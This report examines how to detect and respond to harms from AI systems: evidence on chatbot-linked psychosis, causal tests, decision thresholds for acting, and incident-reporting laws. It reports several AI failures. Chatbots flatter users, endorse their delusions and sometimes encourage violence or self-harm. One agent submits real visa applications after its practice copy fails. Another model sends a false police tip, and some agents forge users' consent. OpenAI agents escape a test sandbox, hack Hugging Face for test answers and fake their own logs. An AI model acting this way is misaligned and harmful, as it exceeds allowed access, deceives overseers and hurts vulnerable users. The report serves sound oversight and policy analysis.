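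Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the likelier cause of the episode and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. Under the UMC system, that would make the chatbot's link to the mania "unlikely". The man's refusal of olanzapine is a separate harm with a stronger link to the chatbot, because the transcript contains the advice and he told staff that a chatbot had influenced him. But he refused the drug again after his care plan had banned ChatGPT, so he might have refused it anyway, and "possible" seems the right rating for the refusal.

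His recovery can't show whether the chatbot caused the harm, because he stopped using recreational drugs, began sleeping normally again, received treatment and lost access to the chatbot at around the same time.

The man later gave the same prompt to a different language model, which advised him to see a doctor. One prompt is weak evidence, but an investigator could repeat the comparison with many prompts and several models.

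Other cases show that judging the cause depends on the exact harm in question. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) summarises the case of a 60-year-old man who became paranoid after replacing table salt with sodium bromide, reportedly on a chatbot's suggestion. Bromide is a known poison that can cause psychosis, so the main open question is what the chatbot wrote, which could be checked in a log. The paper also describes a 19-year-old with psychosis whose chatbot told him that "all chemicals are poisons". He improved after doctors switched him to a long-acting injection, which suggests that missed medication was part of the problem.

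A long chat log can also distract doctors from a physical illness. In *Digital Echo Chambers*, Aquilina (2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose chatbot had suggested over thousands of messages that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever, a racing heart and fluctuating confusion, which can be signs of an illness affecting the brain, and her doctors ordered extensive physical tests.

Abesadze and colleagues say they analysed 35 "instances", but these are publications rather than individual patients. They include opinion articles, a survey of 1,004 students and a review of news stories.

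### Press accounts and hospital records

*Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) reviews 71 news articles about 36 cases, found through Google News. Suicide was the outcome in 35 of the 61 articles with complete information on severity. These figures count articles, not cases, so a death that five newspapers covered counts five times. Several of the search phrases also contained the word "suicide", so the results can't show how common suicide is compared with delusions.

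More than half of those 61 articles relied on chat logs or screenshots, and only one cited police or medical documents. Newspapers can therefore often establish what a chatbot wrote, but rarely whether the person was already ill. The review is good evidence of how the press describes these cases, but it does not verify them.

Hospital records include diagnoses, which news stories lack. In the Tennessee study, Bergson and colleagues compared the 28 patients whose chatbot use had apparently worsened their psychosis with two other groups. One had 17 patients with psychotic disorders who used AI for ordinary things such as recipes. The other had 28 patients whose delusions involved AI but whose notes recorded no chatbot use.

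Of the patients whose psychosis had apparently worsened, 61% were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of the ordinary users and 29% of those who only had delusions about AI. This could mean that chatbots are most harmful early in the illness, that people in a first episode use chatbots more, or that doctors ask new patients more questions. The raters judged that the chatbot had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only 3 of the 28 cases, and had amplified existing symptoms in 18.

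The Danish record study has a similar limit. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, the researchers found 38 patients by searching notes for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". This search can find cases that doctors suspected and recorded, but it can't compare users with non-users. Both studies also miss anyone who never saw a psychiatrist.

Reports from relatives and friends can make an illness look newer than it is. In the survey by Morrin and colleagues, 55% of people reporting for themselves mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 9% of those reporting for someone else, whose form did not ask about one. The clinicians who coded the reports also had trouble telling whether an illness was new (kappa = 0.35), and the claim that chatbots cause psychosis depends on that judgement.

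### What the chat logs show

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, a study by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, examined 391,562 messages from 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them. The researchers used software to check each message for 28 behaviors, such as claiming sentience or encouraging self-harm. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within its next three messages.

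The chatbots' replies to dangerous messages are harder to excuse. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged or assisted it in 33.3%. When users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%.

These logs are strong evidence of how the chatbots behaved with these users. They can't show that the behaviour caused the delusions, because the study has no logs from similar people who stayed well. If chatbots also flattered healthy users in 70% of messages, flattery alone would not explain who became ill.

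In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tried to work out who was influencing whom, apparently using the same people's logs. They used software to mark whether each message endorsed a delusion, then fitted a statistical model in which each delusional message makes later ones more likely, with an effect that fades over time. The model fitted much better when it included the chatbot's influence on the user. The test statistic was 2,988, while chance alone would rarely produce more than 8.

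Users' delusional messages had a strong effect on the chatbot, but that effect halved in less than half a turn. The chatbot's effect on users was weaker but lasted nearly twice as long. The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest effect overall, roughly tripling, on average, the odds that it would endorse a delusion again. Its messages raised the corresponding odds for users by a factor of about 1.5 on average. If this is right, developers should test both whether a model avoids bad replies and whether it can recover after one.

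Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that one thing can predict another without causing it. Suppose a user hints at a delusion, the chatbot spells it out, and the user then states it openly. The software might miss the hint, so the chatbot would appear to have raised the delusion first even if the user already believed it. Human raters judged that about a third of the user messages the software marked as delusional were not, so labeling errors could matter.

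The results also depend on the definition of a delusional message. The earlier analysis found signs of delusion in more than 45% of all messages, while Mehta and colleagues' stricter rule gives about 22%.

### Do chatbots cause psychosis, or does psychosis take up chatbots?

Chatbots might cause or worsen psychosis by reinforcing odd ideas. Friends or family usually express some doubt about such ideas, but a chatbot may agree at any hour and supply new evidence. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that this could mislead even a perfectly rational user. The title's causal claim is about simulated users, so the paper suggests the mechanism is plausible but can't show how often it operates in real people.

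The opposing view is that psychosis draws its themes from the technology of the time. Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, point out that people have built new technologies into their delusions for more than a century, including radio and television and, later, satellites and websites. The Tennessee patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use fit this pattern. On this view, the person would have become ill at about the same time without AI, but with different delusions.

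Heavy use could also be an early symptom of illness. Someone who is becoming manic sleeps little, talks a great deal and exhausts their friends, so they may turn to a chatbot, which can reply at any hour. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose a feedback loop between user and chatbot but consider it equally plausible that an existing vulnerability leads to intensive use, which then makes the illness worse.

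The comparison with older technology is limited, because a radio could not respond to a listener's private theory as an AI system can. But agreeing with a user doesn't by itself make a reply harmful. Mehta and colleagues note that contradicting a delusion often fails too, so the outcome should be compared with what would have happened after a better reply, which nobody observed.

The two views also concern slightly different questions. Chatbots might not change how many people develop psychosis but still make some of them sicker or keep them from treatment. The evidence for this kind of harm is fairly good, because transcripts contain the harmful advice and some patients acted in line with it. The evidence that chatbots make otherwise healthy people psychotic is much weaker, because it rests on a few cases, most of which had another possible cause.

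### What would decide between them

A *cohort study* would follow a large group of people, record their chatbot use, and count how many later developed psychosis. At the background rate of about 27 new cases per 100,000 people a year, 100,000 heavy users would have about 27 cases in a year. If heavy use doubled the risk, there would be about 54, too many to attribute to chance. With 10,000 heavy users, the same doubling would raise the expected number from about three to five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Detecting a 10% increase in risk would take about three million heavy users, even if researchers knew the background rate exactly.

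The study would need usage records from before anyone fell ill, because people remember their chatbot use differently after a breakdown. Researchers should also exclude use in the last few months before the first symptoms. Tong and colleagues report that anxiety, depression and irritability commonly appear two to four weeks before delusions do, so heavy use in that period may result from the illness. Some signs appear years earlier, so researchers would also have to compare people with similar mental health at the start.

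Another test is whether cases fall after a company makes a model less sycophantic. They should fall if chatbots affect the illness, but stay about the same if chatbots only supply its themes. But dates alone can mislead. Morrin and colleagues point out that ChatGPT also gained the ability to draw on past chats in April 2025, the month of the flattering update, so a rise in cases after that month could be due to either change.

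Companies could get better evidence from their A/B tests. These assign users to versions at random, so people who are becoming ill should be equally common in both groups. With a million users in each group for two weeks, only about ten people per group would develop psychosis, too few to compare. But if 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, each group would have about 700 such users, and a 20% difference would be detectable. The company would need a detector that works equally well on both versions. Mehta and colleagues rightly say that deliberately provoking delusions would be unethical, but analysing a finished test exposes nobody to new risk.

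Tests with *simulated users* are the quickest option. A researcher scripts a user whose beliefs become steadily stranger, or has a second language model play one, and then grades the chatbot's replies. Bergson and colleagues cite simulations in which GPT-4o did particularly badly in long conversations, while GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely to challenge delusions. The conversations need to be long because users can drift towards delusions over days or weeks, as *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes.

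A simulated user can't become psychotic, so these tests can only show which models behave worse, but they are much more useful alongside the other evidence. If the models that do worst in simulations also have the most cases per user, after adjusting for differences between their users, the theory that chatbots only supply themes for delusions becomes hard to defend.

### A procedure for five similar reports

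Suppose five families report within a month that a relative became convinced of a great scientific discovery while using the same chatbot. An investigator could proceed as follows:

1. Check that the reports concern five different people and meet the case definition. Get permission to copy each person's full chat history, and ask the company to preserve its records and the model version. One conversation isn't enough, since Shah and Morrin could not rule out that their patient had asked for flattery in another chat.
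2. Draw up a timeline for each person from relatives and medical notes before reading the chats. Include changes in sleep, mood, work, medication and drug use. Then add the first heavy use of the chatbot and the first delusional message, noting who wrote it.
3. Have a clinician look for other causes, including physical illness. The questions in *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* cover why the person uses AI, how attached they are to it and how it affects their daily life. Ask about the content of the chats too, because *The Parallel Consultation* warns that some patients mention using a chatbot but not what they told it.
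4. Record what happened when the person stopped or resumed using the chatbot, and everything else that changed in the same weeks. Never ask someone to resume as a test.
5. Rerun the conversations from just before the first delusional reply, many times, on the same version and on at least one other.
6. Have two people grade each case separately with the UMC categories. They should grade the start of the illness, its worsening and any refusal of treatment as different harms.
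7. Compare the five cases. If four people used the same model version, find out how common it was. If 70% of all users had it, at least four of five would have it by chance about half the time. If only 10% had it, the probability would be about 1 in 2,200.
8. Write down the best rival explanation and what would count against it. If the rival is that these people were already ill and sought out the chatbot, ask for their usage records and medical notes from the previous year. Heavy use that began months before any change in sleep or mood would weaken that explanation, while a sudden increase after such a change would support it.

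## Deciding when to act and whom to tell

After working through those five cases, an investigator might put the chance that the chatbot contributed to the delusions at 20%. That could be ample reason to act or far too little, depending on what acting would cost and how much harm it would prevent. The basic rule is to act if

*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the signal is real, *L* is the loss that acting would prevent if it is real, and *C* is the cost of acting. Dividing both sides by *L* gives a threshold: act when *p* is above *C*/*L*. If acting costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 50, a probability of 2% is enough. A team that acted on 100 such signals would spend 100 and prevent, on average, two losses of 50, so it would break even despite 98 false alarms.

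*L* is only the harm that acting would prevent. If a company already plans to withdraw a model next week, a warning today can prevent at most a week's harm. *C* includes what users lose, which can be a lot, as the grief of Replika users showed. The rule also helps explain why the CDC could reasonably postpone RotaShield on inconclusive evidence. Rotavirus season was months away in most of the country, so a short delay would do little harm.

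### Graded responses

A team rarely has to choose between doing nothing and shutting a product down. This table uses invented figures in arbitrary units, and each row includes the steps above it:

| Response | Total cost | Loss prevented if the harm is real | Best choice when the probability is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch more closely | 1 | 50 | 2–4% |
| Ask the developer | 5 | 150 | 4–10% |
| Test the model | 20 | 300 | 10–30% |
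| Warn users | 80 | 500 | 30–73% |
| Restrict the product | 300 | 800 | Over 73% |

The thresholds come from comparing each response with the one before it. Warning users costs 60 more than testing and prevents 200 more in harm, so it becomes worthwhile at a probability of 60/200, or 30%. Comparing each response only with doing nothing can favor a worse one. Restricting the product beats doing nothing above 300/800, or 37.5%, but at a probability of 50% its expected net benefit is 100, compared with 170 for a warning.

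If the probability that the problem is real is 20%, the investigator should test the model. Suppose the test gives a bad result for 90% of real problems and 10% of false alarms. A bad result would raise the probability to 69%, which justifies a warning. A good result would lower it to about 3%, and the team could go back to watching. The table understates the value of the low-effort steps because much of their benefit comes from improving the next decision.

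The thresholds for acting are lower when the harm is more severe. If the harm were ten times as bad and the downsides of acting stayed the same, a warning would be worthwhile at 3% and a restriction at about 7%. So a team could reasonably warn people about a possible cause of suicide on evidence too weak to justify a warning about deleted files.

In practice *p* is a guess, and people disagree about *C* because they don't all bear it. A company loses revenue when it restricts a product, while its users bear most of the harm when it doesn't, so the company will tend to want more evidence before acting. Abraham and colleagues leave the design of such thresholds for different audiences to future work. It would help a team to write its own table before it has a signal to argue about, and to set a date for revisiting each decision. If cases are doubling every month, most of the loss that a warning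 would have prevented could occur during a two-month test.

Governments face the same choice with higher stakes. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this an "evidence dilemma" because acting too early can lock in bad policy, while waiting can leave people exposed to harm. It recommends making companies disclose more so that later decisions rest on better evidence.

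### Six phases of an AI harm

Abraham and colleagues propose matching the response to the phase a harm has reached, as health agencies did during the COVID-19 pandemic. They suggest passive scanning for the first two phases and immediate investigation for the third and fourth. The responses for the last two phases extend their scheme.

| Phase | What it means | Response |
|---|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident, though some may have happened | Passive scanning |
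| Rare occurrence | Scattered incidents, at a very low rate | Passive scanning |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use | Immediate investigation |
| Endemic, unmitigated | A steady, high rate that controls haven't reduced | Immediate investigation and damage control |
| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue, but controls have made them rarer and milder | Audit the controls |
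| Rare, mitigated | Few incidents, of low severity | Light monitoring for a relapse |

The scheme gives a government with limited staff a reason to look at growth as well as size. It is less helpful when a rare harm starts to grow, which is the point that matters most for early detection. Under the paper's scoring rules, a low but rising rate qualifies as both "rare occurrence" and "rapid expansion", so the same harm could call for passive scanning or an immediate investigation. In the driverless-car data, none of the 128 months was placed in the rare phase. A team using the scheme should treat any growth in a rare harm as a reason to investigate.

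The labels can also depend on judgement. Under the six-phase rules, deepfakes have been endemic and mitigated since March 2022. Abraham and colleagues call them unmitigated in their main text because they know of no intervention that has structurally reduced the risk. Their reasoning is sensible, but the two labels lead to very different responses. The rules also put driverless cars in the rapid expansion phase in February 2025, mainly because more of them were on the road.

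Knowing the phase helps little if nobody can act on it. After one of its self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, Uber immediately suspended all its autonomous driving. A few companies run self-driving cars in identifiable fleets under government permits, so a regulator knows whom to call. By contrast, programmers had copied deepfake tools thousands of times before any authority took an interest, and no one can recall software from anonymous users' computers.

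For open software, then, most of *L* disappears on the day of release, so a weak signal before release may justify more action than a strong one a year later. After release, the platforms where people find the tools or share the results are the remaining places to act. Abraham and colleagues report that adjusted deepfake risk fell by 1.78 standard deviations after TikTok introduced a policy in August 2020, and that later international agreements had no such effect. This is weak evidence that TikTok's policy worked, because the database had well under one deepfake incident a month at the time and the unadjusted average rose slightly.

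### Who must report what

Most people who find a harm early have no legal duty to tell anyone. Reporting laws mainly cover developers, and as of early December 2026, many harms in small communities would fall below the laws' thresholds.

The European Union's AI Act defines a *serious incident* as one that directly or indirectly leads to any of four outcomes: death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that industry has criticised several of these terms as vague. Two sets of duties use the definition:

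- Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces these rules. It has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026.
- Providers of *high-risk* systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, will have two days to report a serious infrastructure disruption, ten days for a death and 15 days for anything else. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

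According to another law firm, Taylor Wessing (2025), the deadline for high-risk systems starts when the provider establishes a causal link or sees a "reasonable likelihood" of one. The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. These rules suit early detection because a team that waited for a "certain" rating on the UMC scale would almost never report a delusion.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the most powerful AI models, known as frontier models. Sidhu and colleagues list the law's four kinds of *critical safety incident*: access to or theft of a model's weights that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Catastrophic means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries,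 or more than $1 billion in damage. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm. Developers have 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

From the beginning of 2027, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 cut the limit to 72 hours. But they use essentially the same definition, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), so the same few events will be reported sooner.

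The federal process is newer and looser. In October 2026, a White House task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put Emil Michael, a defence official, in charge of designing the disclosure process. Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for training and evaluating AI agents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains their main new term, *control incident*, as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. One likely example involves an Anthropic model that was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications over several months.

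Two harms from earlier sections show how these rules would treat a problem in a small community:

| Rules | A chatbot-related delusion that puts someone in hospital | An agent that deletes a user's files |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | Arguably reportable | Only if the damage is serious |
| EU, high-risk systems (postponed) | Only if the system counts as high-risk | Only if the system counts as high-risk |
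| California, and New York and Illinois from 2027 | Very unlikely | No |
| Federal guidance (voluntary) | No | Only if it happens during training or testing and breaks the operator's controls |

The EU's definition has no minimum number of victims, which makes it the best suited to a harm that affects few people. Reporting still depends on the developer hearing about the case and accepting that its model may have contributed. The definition would probably also exclude milder harms that add up. If a companion app caused 10,000 people to each lose some sleep and a few friends, there might not be a single case that counted as a serious incident. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* criticises the Commission's draft guidance for assuming single failures with a simple cause.

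California's definition would also miss the agents that forged their users' consent. They deceived users, while the law is concerned with deceiving the developer.

California's 15-day reporting deadline also offers limited protection, because it starts only when the developer discovers the incident. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, so most of the delay came before such a deadline would have started.

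### The Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents tested these rules on an event that almost everyone considered serious. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes what happened. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with their safety filters off, inside a network with no direct route to the internet. The models found a previously unknown flaw in a service that fetched software packages, and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, then broke in using stolen credentials and other methods.

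Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing. As with the matplotlib incident, the victim was technically skilled and had somewhere to publish. OpenAI had already noticed irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. But OpenAI limited outside investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked.

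At a hearing in August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The remaining ground for a report was deception, and the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. KQED points out that the law excludes safety evaluations, but the exclusion covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, so a lawyer could argue that faking logs was a different behaviour. The lawyer would still have to show that it materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

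The office defended the result by telling Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is reasonable as a general principle, but if a swarm of agents can break out of one company and into another without triggering the law, it will produce very few reports. California found another way to respond in November, when its attorney general sued OpenAI, saying that a lack of safeguards had led to the hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026).

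OpenAI notified the EU, though it may not have had to. The attack killed no one and disrupted no critical infrastructure. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta note that the guidance isn't binding. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, also questions whether OpenAI had to report the attack.

A vague rule may have worked better than a precise one here, because a cautious company will report when it is unsure. But a vague rule doesn't reliably lead companies to report. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report about another security incident, known as RubyGems.

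The notification also gave the EU something to follow up. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It had judged the material from OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient. Anthropic's model had also broken into outside organisations. Bloomberg has since reported that formal cases against both companies could open in December or January, with possible fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*).

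### Proposals for reform

The think tank GovAI uses the Hugging Face breach as its main example in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (GovAI, 2026). It recommends that reporting laws cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. Those two changes would have brought the breach within California's law. GovAI also wants independent investigations of serious cases, better ways to trace which agent did what, rules on what data developers must keep, and follow-up to make sure they fix the fault and share the lessons. The data rule could also help with psychological harms if it required companies to keep old model versions.

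California may go further. In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations to expand incident reporting and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The office that receives the reports currently lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. OpenAI's leaders had opposed California's first AI safety bill, but since the breach the company has also asked for a stronger law.

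All of these proposals concentrate on the largest developers. Matias and Zhang argue that the cost and computing power used to train a model poorly predict its risk once people turn it into an agent. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm that adapts as it spreads between devices, which no frontier developer would have seen. Matias and Zhang would base the rules on a system's autonomy, its tools and where people use it, and would collect reports from everyone in the supply chain. This is probably the more important reform for harms in small communities, because it could reach the maker of a companion app that runs on someone else's model, but it would be much harder to enforce against thousands of small firms and hobbyists.

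NASA's system for reporting aviation near misses succeeds partly because people who report get something in return. Under a long-standing Federal Aviation Administration policy, a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. The October federal guidance is a start, since it defines a *control near miss* and gives companies a channel for reporting one.

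A near miss is harder to define for a chatbot than for aircraft, where it means two planes passing too close. One example might be a conversation in which the model endorsed a user's delusion but a relative stepped in before the user came to harm. The developer would see only the conversation, so it might have to report the endorsement without knowing what happened next.

Companies and officials raise three main objections to wider reporting, one of which is the burden on firms, especially small ones. Abraham and colleagues suggest deadlines that vary with severity, from 24 hours for the worst incidents to 15 days for the mildest. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) favour combining mandatory reports with voluntary ones and reports from the public. A small app maker could then be legally required to report only deaths and serious injuries, and could use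 a simple form to report anything else voluntarily.

Liability is a harder problem. Hoefer points out that a candid report sets out what failed and what engineers knew, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor wants. GovAI proposes pilot *safe harbours*, which would give companies some legal protection for reporting early and honestly. If this protection is too broad, an injured user could lose the best evidence in the case. A fair compromise might be to keep the report out of court but let lawyers obtain the underlying logs and emails, though companies would still worry that lawyers would use the report to find evidence.

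Keeping incident reports secret also has a drawback. California exempts them from its public-records law and, from 2027, will publish only an anonymised annual summary. The totals could hide a pattern in one product, and another developer whose product has the same fault might never hear of it.

The third objection is that regulators will get more trivial reports than they can handle. At 20 minutes each, 10,000 near misses a year would occupy about two people, which a state could afford. A million would need about 200 people. Regulators could ask for individual reports of anything new or serious and a monthly count of the rest by category, and have someone read the entries filed under "other".

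### Whom to tell, and how much

The developer is usually the right place to start, because it has the logs and can fix the fault, but it also has reasons to delay. Security researchers who find a software flaw often give the company 90 days before they publish. That is too long for a harm that is putting people in hospital, so a team might ask for a reply within two weeks and say whom it will tell next. Moderators of the affected forum should hear at about the same time as the developer, since they can post advice where the people most at risk will read it.

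The next step is to tell a regulator, although an outside team shouldn't expect much from it. Anyone can report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, but according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, the office must review developers' reports and "may" review those from the public. The form also includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use of a model, which an outsider often can't answer.

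A public warning reaches the most people and is the hardest to take back. People can also exaggerate it when they repeat it. Abraham and colleagues recall an AI Incident Database blog post that described deepfake fraud as "a default business model". Four days later, *The Guardian* reported the post as a study. A team should therefore state its uncertainty in the first sentence, for example "we think there is about a one in three chance that this is real", because people who repeat the warning may leave out a later caveat.

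A public warning about deliberate misuse can spread the harm. Suppose a warning about a new "nudify" app reaches a million people and helps 50 of them avoid becoming victims. If 1 in 10,000 readers tries the app because of the warning, the app gains 100 users. If half of those users each make a fake image of one person, there are 50 new victims, as many as the warning protected.

The team can improve those odds by leaving out whatever an offender would need. Schools can tell parents that such images are circulating and where to get them removed, without naming the app. The team can give the app's name privately to app stores, payment companies and the police. If the flaw is in a commercial chatbot, the team can publish the details once the developer has fixed it. If it is in an open model that people have already downloaded, no fix will reach every copy, and it may be best to share the details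 only with people who can defend against the flaw, for as long as the details stay secret.
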